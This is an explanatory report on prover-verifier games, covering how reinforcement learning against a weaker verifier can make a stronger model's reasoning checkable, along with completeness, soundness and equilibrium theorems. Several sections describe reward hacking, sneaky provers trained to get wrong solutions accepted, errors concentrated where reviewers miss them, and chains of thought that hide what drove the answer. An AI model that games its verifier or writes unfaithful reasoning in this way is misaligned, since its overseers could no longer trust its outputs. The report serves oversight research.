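# Why a weaker verifier must rely on justifications, and how that pushes a stronger prover toward checkable reasoning

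## Provers, verifiers and learning from a checker's verdict

In computer science, a prover gives an answer and a justification for it, and a verifier judges whether the answer is correct. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems require, have analysed such pairs since the 1980s. AI researchers later adopted the idea to train language models. A strong model acts as the prover and writes solutions to problems. A second model acts as the verifier and judges them, and the strong model's reward depends on the verdict.

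The verifier is often weaker than the prover. Developers may pick a small model as the verifier because it is cheap to run or because they trust it more, and the prover can then solve some problems that the verifier cannot. The capability gap is the difference between what the prover can solve and what the verifier can solve unaided within its computing budget. A person can also be the weaker verifier, for example when checking a model's proof of a theorem they could not have proved themselves.

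### Written reasoning and how reward changes it

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and each token depends on all the text before it. Given a math problem, a current model usually writes out some reasoning and then a final answer. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a sample problem that asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The model's solution computes 3 × 3 = 9 and then 5 × 9 = 45, and gives 45 as the final answer.

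Researchers call the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer the chain of thought, and writing them helps the model get the answer right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a fairly small version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on school math problems that take two to eight steps. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first and 5.2% when it had to give the answer straight away. Today's models are far stronger, but they still write their reasoning before the answer.

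Reinforcement learning can improve these solutions without showing the model a good one. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The model receives a question and writes several candidate solutions. A verifier gives each solution a 1 if it judges it correct and a 0 otherwise. An update to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, then makes the solutions that scored 1 more likely and the rest less likely, and the loop repeats with another question.

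The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published the details of one such run. For each question its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions, and the training program turned each solution's reward r into an "advantage" A by comparing it with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and that the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. (DeepSeek-AI also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) The mean reward is 0.25, so a correct solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and an incorrect one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are incorrect, every reward equals the mean and the model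 learns nothing from that question. Over the whole run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The reward for accuracy depended only on the final answer, but the update applied to the whole text. If the father's age comes out as 45, every token leading to that answer becomes more likely, whether or not it helped. DeepSeek-AI deliberately required only that the reasoning come before the answer, and the reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. A reward can therefore shape a model's written reasoning as well as its accuracy, provided that the score depends partly on that reasoning.

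### Verifiers that are themselves models

DeepSeek-AI's verifier for mathematics was a rule that compared the number in the model's answer box with a ground-truth label, a correct answer known in advance. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code on test cases. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on automatic checks like these as the dominant method for models that reason at length. The mathematical rule is an answer-only verifier, whose verdict depends on the final answer, not on the reasoning behind it.

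Rules like these need answers that a program can recognise. No simple rule can grade an essay, medical advice or a proof in ordinary prose, and a question that nobody has answered has no label to check against. People can grade some of this material, but not as fast as training requires. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions at every training step, for 10,400 steps, or more than 5.3 million solutions in total. Grading them at one minute each would take 44 people a year of full-time work, and a solution that runs to thousands of tokens could take longer than a minute to grade.

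Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements and train a reward model to imitate them. The reward model takes in a piece of text and returns a number, which serves as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the judgements are people's preferences among a model's responses. The judgements can also come from another model. For example, DeepSeek-AI trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared.

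A learned verifier does the same job for correctness. Cobbe and colleagues built one that takes a problem and a candidate solution and returns the probability that the solution is correct. To train it, they had a language model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. For each test problem, the model again wrote 100 solutions, and the one the verifier scored highest became the final output. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have. They expected the method to work partly because they considered verification "a simpler task than generation".

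Their verifier had weaknesses that come with the method. Its training labels depended only on the final number, so solutions that reached the right number through flawed reasoning were labeled correct. Accuracy also began to fall when the verifier chose among more than about 400 candidates. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to solutions that fool the verifier, which a wider search is more likely to find.

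Reinforcement learning searches much harder than that, because it changes the model toward whatever scores well. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing the task any better. DeepSeek-AI had seen this happen, so it used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It did use them for general tasks, but added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. How far a prover can exploit a learned verifier depends largely on how good the verifier is, and complexity theory has precise terms for what a good one would be.

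### Completeness and soundness

In complexity theory, an interactive proof system pairs a prover that has unlimited computing power but may cheat with an honest verifier that has limited computing power. The two exchange messages about a yes-or-no question until the verifier decides the answer. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave both roles to neural networks. They trained the verifier to answer correctly and the prover to get a "yes" from the verifier, whether or not "yes" is correct. The prover's messages are therefore useful to the verifier only so far as the verifier can check them.

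A verifier is complete if, whenever the correct answer is "yes", some prover can convince it to answer "yes". It is sound if, whenever the correct answer is "no", no prover can trick it into answering "yes". Interactive proofs usually allow a small probability of error. Either property is easy to get without the other, since a verifier that always answers "yes" is complete and one that always answers "no" is sound, but neither helps determine the correct answer.

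Completeness requires only that one good justification exists for each true claim. Soundness is harder to achieve, because the verifier must reject every justification that any prover might produce for a false claim. Nobody can test a language model against every possible prover, so in machine learning soundness has to be defined relative to a class of provers, such as those that a particular training method can produce. Checkability is the combination of completeness and soundness, relative to a particular verifier. Trained models tend to be checkable to a degree, with some rate of error in both properties.

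Factoring shows how a weak verifier can have both properties in full. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest from around 1960 in which he had five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. The plain method is to divide by each prime up to the square root, which is just under 90. There are 24 such primes, and the first that divides 8051 is the 23rd, 83. Pomerance knew he had time for the divisions, but he spent the first couple of minutes looking for a cleverer method, started dividing too late, and missed the problem.

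Anyone told that 8051 is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The same check works when a prover claims that a number is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The verifier accepts if the prover supplies two such numbers and they multiply to the number in question. This verifier is complete, since every composite number has a pair of factors that a prover could send. It is also sound, since a prover can't find such a pair for a number that isn't composite. For instance, 8053 is prime, so no two smaller whole numbers multiply to it. The verifier doesn't need to know how to factor numbers or to trust the prover.

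The difference in effort is much larger for longer numbers. In September 2026, Weis published the two prime factors of a 270-digit number, which he had found with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). The search took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of work on a single graphics processor (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026). Checking the result still takes one multiplication, which an ordinary laptop does in a fraction of a second. Nobody has published a fast factoring method for ordinary computers.

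### Answer, justification and internal computation

In the contest problem, the answer is that 8051 is composite, and the justification is the product 83 × 97. The prover may have found 83 by trying the primes in order. Or it may have noticed that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7); this was the shortcut Pomerance had been looking for. The multiplication is the same either way, so the verifier can't tell from it which method the prover used.

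Something similar happened in public shortly before Weis's result. The engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number online and said it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number that had gone unfactored since 1991. He said almost nothing about his method, except to mention, perhaps jokingly, pencil and paper. Hall pointed out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that a single division was enough to confirm the result.

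The same distinction applies to language models. The answer is the final output, such as "45". The justification is the written reasoning that supports it. The internal computation is the arithmetic inside the network that produces every token, including those in the reasoning, and it is not visible in the text.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a version of Claude adds 36 and 59 to get 95. The network runs two processes in parallel, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly. Asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. This is a good justification of 95 that a child could check, but it is not how the network reached the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written,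 but had to learn to do them "in its head" without any such guide.

Claude gave that explanation after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and since each token depends on the text before it, the written steps can help produce the answer. The gap between 20.6% and 5.2% in the 2021 experiment suggests that they often do. But the model may also rely on something it doesn't write down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took their answer from a hint in the question and left the hint out of their reasoning. It also reviews work which found that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model cannot do the task without it.

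*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning affected its answer, and whether a second model could tell from the reasoning which answer it supported. Rewarding correct final answers was not enough to ensure either property. This is unsurprising, because a rule that checks the answer against a ground-truth label never uses the reasoning. A verifier that has no label and cannot solve the problem must rely on the reasoning. Developers can train a model against such a verifier, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it rewarded a strong model for solutions that a much weaker model could check.

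## The argument, premise by premise

The idea behind OpenAI's experiment is that this reward makes the strong model's solutions easier to check. It rests on four premises:

1. The verifier cannot settle the answer from the problem alone.
2. The justification carries evidence of correctness that the verifier can extract more cheaply than it could solve the problem.
3. Training makes the verifier use that evidence and not a shortcut.
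4. The prover's reward rises with acceptance, so solutions whose correctness is easy to see become more likely.

If all four premises hold, the prover's reasoning should become more checkable for that verifier. A further claim is that it becomes more legible to people, meaning they can tell from the justification, usually under a time limit, whether the solution is correct. This doesn't follow from the premises, none of which is about people.

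The full argument is a reconstruction from several sources. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper on OpenAI's experiment, assumes premise 1, that the verifier "cannot independently produce a solution", however much data it has. It describes a general form of premise 2, that judging solutions is easier than generating them, as a hypothesis behind many proposals for supervising strong AI systems. Anil and colleagues were already concerned with premise 3, and looked for versions of the game in which the verifier learns a reliable way of checking. Both groups build premise 4 into the prover's reward. The claim about people is a finding from OpenAI's experiment on one dataset of school math problems.

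### Whether the verifier needs the reasoning

Premise 1 rules out a verifier that can solve the problem itself. A verifier that could work out that Shawna's father is 45 would need only the last line of a solution. It could accept every solution that ends in 45 and reject the rest, so the prover would gain nothing by explaining its answer well.

Whether premise 1 holds depends on the verifier's computation budget as well as its size. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), for example, instructs its verifiers to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and a verifier can use that reasoning to solve the problem itself. A simple test is to delete the prover's reasoning and keep only its answer. If the verdicts are just as accurate, premise 1 is false for that verifier on those problems.

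A verifier may try to solve a problem even when it can't. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 language models as verifiers and found that they tend to write their own solution and compare it with the one they are checking. On hard problems their own solution was often wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions. So premise 1 can be true while the verifier still judges mainly by the answer. Being unable to solve the problem gives the verifier a reason to read the justification, but something else has to ensure that it does.

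### Whether checking is cheaper than solving

Premise 2 is plainly true of factoring, where one multiplication checks an answer that took a long search to find. It isn't guaranteed to hold for solutions written in ordinary prose. The premise would be false if the justification didn't help the verifier judge more accurately, or if checking the justification took as much work as solving the problem.

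*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from advanced mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then judged each step of their own work, and human annotators marked the same steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get equal scores for writing and judging, so a higher judging score means that the model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. This is evidence that the models can check, but each checker was as strong as the writer, and the comparison measures accuracy rather than the effort checking takes.

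Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested much weaker readers. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, cut each one off at various points, and had two small models finish the problem from there. A strong model scored well if its partial reasoning helped the small models reach the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last, but accurate models did not always score poorly. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, came first.

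Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct. On competition mathematics, the small models judged more accurately when the reasoning came from a model with a high score. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared after accounting for length. Their explanation is that a small model can redo a line of arithmetic, but it can't use the text to work out a scientific fact it hasn't learned. Premise 2 may therefore hold for one subject and fail for another, even with the same prover and verifier.

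In some fields there may be no useful justification to write. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain in words how they know whose it is.

### Whether the verifier learns to use it

Training a verifier on labeled solutions rewards it for using any feature that predicts the label. If incorrect solutions happen to be longer, the verifier can learn to reject long solutions. Premise 3 is that the verifier learns to follow the reasoning instead.

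OpenAI's experiment created a shortcut of this kind. It trained one model in two roles, rewarding it for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played the helpful prover and incorrect when it played the sneaky prover. Most correct solutions in the verifier's later training data therefore came from the helpful prover, and most incorrect ones from the sneaky prover. If the two wrote in different styles, the verifier could learn to judge solutions by their style and ignore the mathematics.

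Kirchner and colleagues checked for this by training a very small model to tell which prover had written a solution. They measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure was close to 1 by the end of the first round of training but stayed close to 0.5 in the last round, so the provers' styles had converged, at least as far as a very small model could detect. Under a different reward formula, the two provers remained easy to tell apart and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the first problem caused the second.

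Ruling out one shortcut doesn't show that the verifier follows the reasoning. A more direct test would change either the reasoning or the style of a correct solution while keeping the other fixed. Inserting an error should lower the verifier's score, and rewriting the solution in another style should leave the score about the same. Premise 3 doesn't hold for a verifier that fails these tests, even if it is accurate on ordinary solutions. Such a verifier might even ignore the justification altogether. Anil and colleagues proved that this can be a stable outcome in some versions of the game.

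### Whether acceptance rewards clarity

The verifier gives each solution a convincingness score, v, which serves as part of the prover's reward. Write r(v, 1) for the reward when a solution is correct and r(v, 0) when it is incorrect. Kirchner and colleagues' theory puts two conditions on the helpful prover's reward:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

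Under these conditions, a correct solution always earns more than an incorrect one, and of two correct solutions the more convincing earns more. Premise 4 depends on the second condition. The first needs a ground-truth label, which the training program has and the verifier doesn't. (The formula that worked best in practice departs from the theory: it gives every solution with a below-average score the same penalty, correct or not.)

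Training the prover to score higher makes its reasoning clearer only if clear reasoning raises the score. Reward models in general use don't seem to work this way. When Roytburg and colleagues compared correct solutions to the same problems, the scores from three such models barely correlated with how much the reasoning helped weaker models. The prover must also already write clear solutions occasionally, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model produces.

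An older objection is that rewarding explanations can also encourage bad choices. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had suggested rewarding an AI agent for its overseer's opinion of an action plus how informative the agent's explanation was. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders pointed out that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. The agent would then tend to choose actions that are easy to explain over better ones, or to choose actions that only look good and withhold the explanation. Saunders proposed letting the overseer learn from each explanation, so that a trick no longer earns reward once the agent has explained it. OpenAI's training similarly adds the sneaky prover's solutions to the verifier's next round of training, though there the labels reveal the trick and the prover never explains it.

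Premise 4 would be false if the prover's reward rose during training while its correct solutions became no easier to check. Researchers could test this by giving correct solutions from before and after training to a verifier of the same size that had no part in the training.

### The incentive in numbers

A simple model illustrates how the premises interact. Both the model and its numbers were invented for this report.

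Let a be the probability that the verifier settles the answer itself, in which case it accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one. Otherwise it reads the justification. It then accepts a clear correct solution with probability c, an opaque correct one with probability o, and a plausible wrong one with probability f. The overall chances of acceptance are:

- clear and correct: a + (1 − a)c
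- opaque and correct: a + (1 − a)o
- plausible but wrong: (1 − a)f

The reward for clarity is the difference between the first two, (1 − a)(c − o). Suppose c = 0.9, o = 0.5 and f = 0.3. If the verifier nearly always settles the answer itself (a = 0.95), a clear solution has an advantage of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If it seldom does (a = 0.1), the advantage is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, 18 times as much.

A verifier that is too weak to check anything never settles the answer (a = 0) and can barely tell clear reasoning from opaque reasoning (c = 0.52, o = 0.50), so the advantage is again 0.02. It would presumably also accept plausible wrong solutions about half the time, so the table sets f at 0.50.

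| Verifier | a | c | o | f | Reward for clarity | Plausible wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually solves the problem | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Usually has to read | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Too weak to check | 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The pressure toward clarity is therefore greatest when the capability gap is moderate. As the gap widens, the verifier has to read the justification more often, which raises 1 − a, but eventually it can't follow what it reads, which shrinks c − o. Kirchner and colleagues did get poor results with both their smallest verifier and one as large as the prover, but they suspected that the large one did poorly for a different reason, because a sneaky prover of equal size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

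The same numbers show how much accuracy a prover might give up to be clear. Suppose only correct solutions are rewarded. With a = 0.1, the verifier accepts 91% of clear correct solutions and 55% of opaque ones. The prover then gains from writing clearly even if it solves up to about 40% fewer problems as a result, since 0.55 / 0.91 is about 0.60. With a = 0.95, it gains only if the loss is under about 2%. Researchers call this lost accuracy the legibility tax. When the verifier relies heavily on the justification, the prover can gain from writing clearly even if the tax is large.

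Lowering a increases the reward for deception as well as the reward for clarity, because both contain the factor 1 − a. When a falls from 0.95 to 0.1, the acceptance rate for plausible wrong solutions also rises 18-fold, from 0.015 to 0.27. Choosing a verifier that solves fewer problems therefore can't improve the ratio between the two rewards. Improving it requires a verifier that reads better, with a lower f or a larger difference between c and o. If f rose above about 0.61 while a stayed at 0.1, the verifier would accept a plausible wrong solution more often than an opaque correct one.

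In practice f varies with the prover. Zhou and colleagues found that one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often made surface errors such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it. Nobody had trained either model to fool this verifier. Training on its verdicts could raise the acceptance rate further, because optimisation can concentrate mistakes where the reviewer is least likely to catch them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this happens with AI agents that do research and are reviewed by humans.

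With ground-truth labels, the helpful prover has no incentive to deceive during training, since any wrong solution earns less than any correct one. Without labels, only the verifier's rejections lower the reward for a wrong solution. This exposes a gap in the argument, because checkability requires both completeness and soundness, and the four premises mostly support completeness by explaining why correct solutions become easier to accept. Soundness depends on f staying low as the prover improves, so premise 3 has to hold even for solutions the verifier has never seen. OpenAI trained its sneaky prover to produce such solutions so that the verifier could learn from them.

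Even a sound verifier doesn't make the prover accurate. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the prover to be correct on every problem. Kim and Lee (2026) object in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that a model can give checkable proofs on some problems and wrong answers on others. They define completeness only over the problems the prover gets right, and train a separate model to rewrite a fixed solver's solutions in checkable form. Under their definition, the argument's conclusion is only about how well a verifier can tell the prover's right answers from its wrong ones, not how many are right.

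### From the verifier to people

Kirchner and colleagues use a small model in place of a human judge because it scales better and because researchers can vary its size to study the effect of the capability gap. Neither reason implies that the same reasoning is easy for both to check. For example, a small model can compare forty intermediate results without a lapse in attention, while a person may see at once that an answer is absurd. Kirchner and colleagues called it surprising that legibility to small models seemed to carry over to people.

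Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a protocol in which the verifier is a person, who questions a language model about a claim and accepts the claim after enough checks have passed. A classical verifier carries out every check perfectly, but a person makes mistakes, so the theory needs two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. More checks catch more false claims but also make it more likely that the person will reject a true claim by mistake. If the person gets each check right 98% of the time and the model always answers adequately, the chance of accepting a true claim is guaranteed to be at least 82% after ten checks and 55% after thirty. A justification made of many small steps could suit a program perfectly but tire a human reader.

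Zhang and colleagues' protocol also needs no access to the model's internal computation. They call this "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the person learns whether to accept the claim but not how the model arrived at it. So even if the further claim is true, people would gain only a better way of judging solutions.

A training run in which the verifier's judgements improved but people's did not would be evidence against this premise. One of OpenAI's experiments came close. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on the verifier's score alone, with no reward for correctness and no assigned roles. Over successive rounds the verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions showed no statistically significant improvement. That comparison came from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice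 or fatigue could have hidden a real difference.

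## When a verifier can ignore the justification

Premise 1 has a counterpart in game theory, the mathematics of how agents with different goals respond to one another. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game between a prover and a verifier, and proved that in two of them every stable outcome has a complete and sound verifier. Kirchner and colleagues later proved a similar theorem for written solutions. Both theorems also cover a verifier that knows all the answers and never reads any reasoning. A verifier has to read the reasoning only if it is limited in what it can work out alone, and neither theorem assumes such a limit.

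### Two losses and two kinds of equilibrium

Anil and colleagues' game is about yes-or-no questions. The prover sees a question x and sends a message z. The verifier sees x and z and assigns a probability to each answer. Training lowers each network's loss, a number that measures how far it is from its goal:

verifier's loss = average of −log p(correct answer | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log p("yes" | x, z)

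With base-2 logarithms, a verifier that assigns the correct answer a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1, and a probability of 0 gives an infinite loss.

When the correct answer is "yes", the prover and verifier have the same loss, so they cooperate. When it is "no", the prover can gain only by misleading the verifier. Anil and colleagues wanted both cases because the cooperative one pushes toward completeness and the adversarial one toward soundness.

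A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can lower its loss by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first, anticipating that a follower will pick its best response. A teacher who publishes a marking scheme before an exam is a leader, since the teacher can write the scheme knowing that students will prepare for it.

### Who moves first

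A strategy in this game is a rule for handling every question, not a reply to one of them. The prover and the verifier can choose their rules at the same time, or either can go first. They can also see the question before, between or after these choices. That makes eight orderings:

| Order of events | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Nothing |
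| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, question | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Question, both players at once | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |

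A verifier can become trivial whenever it sees the question before choosing its rule. If the answer is "yes", the rule "always answer yes" has a loss of 0, although it is useless for the next question.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, before seeing the question, the verifier can end up ignoring the prover's messages. Suppose half the answers are "yes", the verifier gives each answer a probability of 0.5 whatever it receives, and the prover always sends the same message. The prover has no reason to send a better message while the verifier ignores it, and the verifier has no reason to react to messages that carry no information. Both have a loss of 1, and neither can lower it alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Anil and colleagues call it a coordination problem.

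A prover that has to commit first does best by being uninformative. Suppose the question is whether a hidden bit is 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. If the prover always reveals the bit, the verifier answers perfectly, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0 whenever the bit is 0, and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover always sends the same empty message, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is only 1. Anil and colleagues named this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

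When the verifier moves first, the result assumes only that at least one rule available to the verifier is complete and sound. If the verifier commits to that rule, the prover's best response is to send valid proofs of true claims, and no message will get a false claim accepted, so the verifier's loss is 0. An incomplete rule rejects some true claim whatever the prover sends, and an unsound rule accepts some false claim if the prover sends the right message, which it will. Either flaw raises the verifier's loss above 0, so the verifier chooses a complete and sound rule in every equilibrium.

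The proof also assumes that the rule is perfect. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that equilibria no longer correspond to valid proof systems once the verifier can choose at random and sometimes accept a false claim. The loss is an average, so a verifier may lower it by doing well on common questions and badly on rare ones, whereas soundness has to hold for every question. In their version of the game, the verifier minimises the sum of its worst error rate on true claims and its worst error rate on false ones. They prove that the equilibria of this game, within a certain tolerance, are exactly the valid proof systems. The remaining difficulty is in training, because a network learns from a sample of questions that may not include the worst one.

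### Two small experiments

Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium directly takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation, which aims for a Nash equilibrium. They then froze the verifier and tested whether it was sound, first by training the prover further and then by using an optimiser to adjust the messages directly until "yes" was as likely as possible. High accuracy during training would not have shown that the verifier was sound, because it might have learned to recognise some habit of the one prover it was trained with. For comparison, they trained other verifiers with a collaborative prover, which was trained to help the verifier answer correctly.

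One task reused the hidden bit, with 16 possible messages. The prover can send message 1 only if the bit is 1 and message 0 only if the bit is 0. It can send the other 14 at any time, so they prove nothing. After about 400 training steps, the verifier was answering "yes" only to message 1. Anil and colleagues also proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, leads to this outcome when neither player leads and the verifier learns much faster than the prover. When the prover leads, it ends up sending only messages that prove nothing.

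The other task used images of 10 by 10 pixels, each red or blue, with a single plus sign three pixels wide. The prover argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could process only part of the image and needed the prover's message to know where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when it was blue. When it was red, the prover sent the location of whichever patch looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

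| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | True claims accepted, either training | False claims rejected, adversarial training | False claims rejected, collaborative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit | Prover trained further | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden bit | Messages optimised | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Coloured plus | Prover trained further | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Coloured plus | Messages optimised | 100% | 99% | 0% |

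The figures in the last two columns fit "specificity", the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and Anil and colleagues call them that elsewhere. Here they label the figures "precision", the share of "yes" verdicts that are right. The figures can't be precision, because a verifier that accepts every true claim gives some correct "yes" verdicts and so has a precision above zero.

The collaborative verifiers probably failed because two cooperating networks can adopt any signal for "yes". In the hidden-bit task, that signal could be one of the 14 messages that prove nothing. The signal works until a dishonest prover sends it when the bit is 0.

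The results for the coloured plus are from the best of four training runs. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout each run, and Anil and colleagues picked the moment when it did best against optimised messages. The experiment shows that a network can learn a nearly sound rule, but not that training will reliably produce one. In both tasks, the verifier also lacks the decisive evidence. It never sees the bit in one task and sees only part of the image in the other, so it could not have answered reliably without the prover.

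### The theorem for written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues extended the theory from yes-or-no questions to problems with many possible answers. Here z is a whole solution, including its final answer, and it counts as correct if that answer matches the ground-truth label. Its convincingness score v lies between 0 and 1. The verifier's loss gives equal weight to solutions from the helpful and sneaky provers.

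The prover's reward is r(v, q), where q is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and 0 if it doesn't. The two conditions on the helpful prover's reward now apply to both roles. Fitting the role takes priority over the score, and among solutions that fit, a higher score earns more.

Theorem 1 lets the provers be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. A verifier and a helpful prover are then part of a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier if and only if both of these hold:

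- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and scores 1.
- Soundness: every incorrect solution to every problem scores 0.

Suppose first that both properties hold. The helpful prover already earns the maximum, r(1, 1). The sneaky prover earns r(0, 1) for any incorrect solution and would earn less for a correct one. The verifier's loss is 0. So none of the three can gain by changing strategy.

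Suppose instead that the three are in equilibrium. The verifier's loss must be 0, because a loss of 0 is achievable and the verifier, as leader, would have chosen it. If the helpful prover gave an incorrect solution to some problem, it could earn more by switching to a correct one. If its solution were correct but scored less than 1, the verifier's loss would be above 0. If any incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover would already be submitting one to earn more, and the verifier's loss would again be above 0. Each case contradicts the equilibrium, so both properties hold.

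Kirchner and colleagues note that language models can represent only some of these mappings and that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. In practice, they approximate the game by alternating between training the verifier and training the provers.

### A verifier that knows every answer

The theorem places no limit on the verifier. The following result is derived from the published definitions, and Kirchner and colleagues do not state it.

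A verifier that knows the correct answer to every problem can ignore the justification and score each solution 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This verifier is sound because every incorrect solution scores 0. It is complete with any helpful prover that always gets the answer right, however badly that prover explains its answers. Theorem 1 implies that such a verifier and prover are part of an equilibrium.

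Compare it with a verifier that follows the reasoning, on the problem about the age of Shawna's father:

| Solution | Score from the answer-only verifier | Score from a verifier that follows the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45, so the answer is 45 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 3 = 45, so the answer is 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 × 3 = 15, so the answer is 15 | 0 | 0 |

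Both verifiers can satisfy the definitions, but only the second rewards the prover for explaining its answer. Completeness requires a score of 1 only for the solution that the helpful prover gives, and soundness concerns only solutions with a wrong final answer. Neither definition constrains the score of a correct answer with missing or nonsensical reasoning.

Kim and Lee come close to this point in a proof about their rewriting model, where they observe that a "perfect classifier" achieves the best possible result for the verifier, and that a verifier in equilibrium needn't be one. Anil and colleagues' theorem has the same gap. If the verifier can use a rule that works out the answer from the question and ignores the message, that rule is complete and sound.

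So equilibrium alone doesn't make reasoning checkable, but adding a limit on the verifier does, at least in the ideal case. Suppose a complete and sound verifier's score depends only on the problem and the final answer. It then accepts the right answer to every problem and rejects every wrong one, so it can judge answers without any reasoning. Therefore, if a complete and sound verifier can't judge answers without reasoning, its score must depend on the reasoning. For at least one problem, two solutions with the same final answer get different scores. That answer must be right, because all wrong solutions score 0. The prover therefore gets a higher score for one correct solution than for another only because of how it justifies the answer.

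Style alone can't earn the higher score either. A sneaky prover could copy a confident tone or a neat layout into a wrong solution, which a sound verifier must reject. A solution can score 1 only if it contains something that no solution with a wrong answer can contain.

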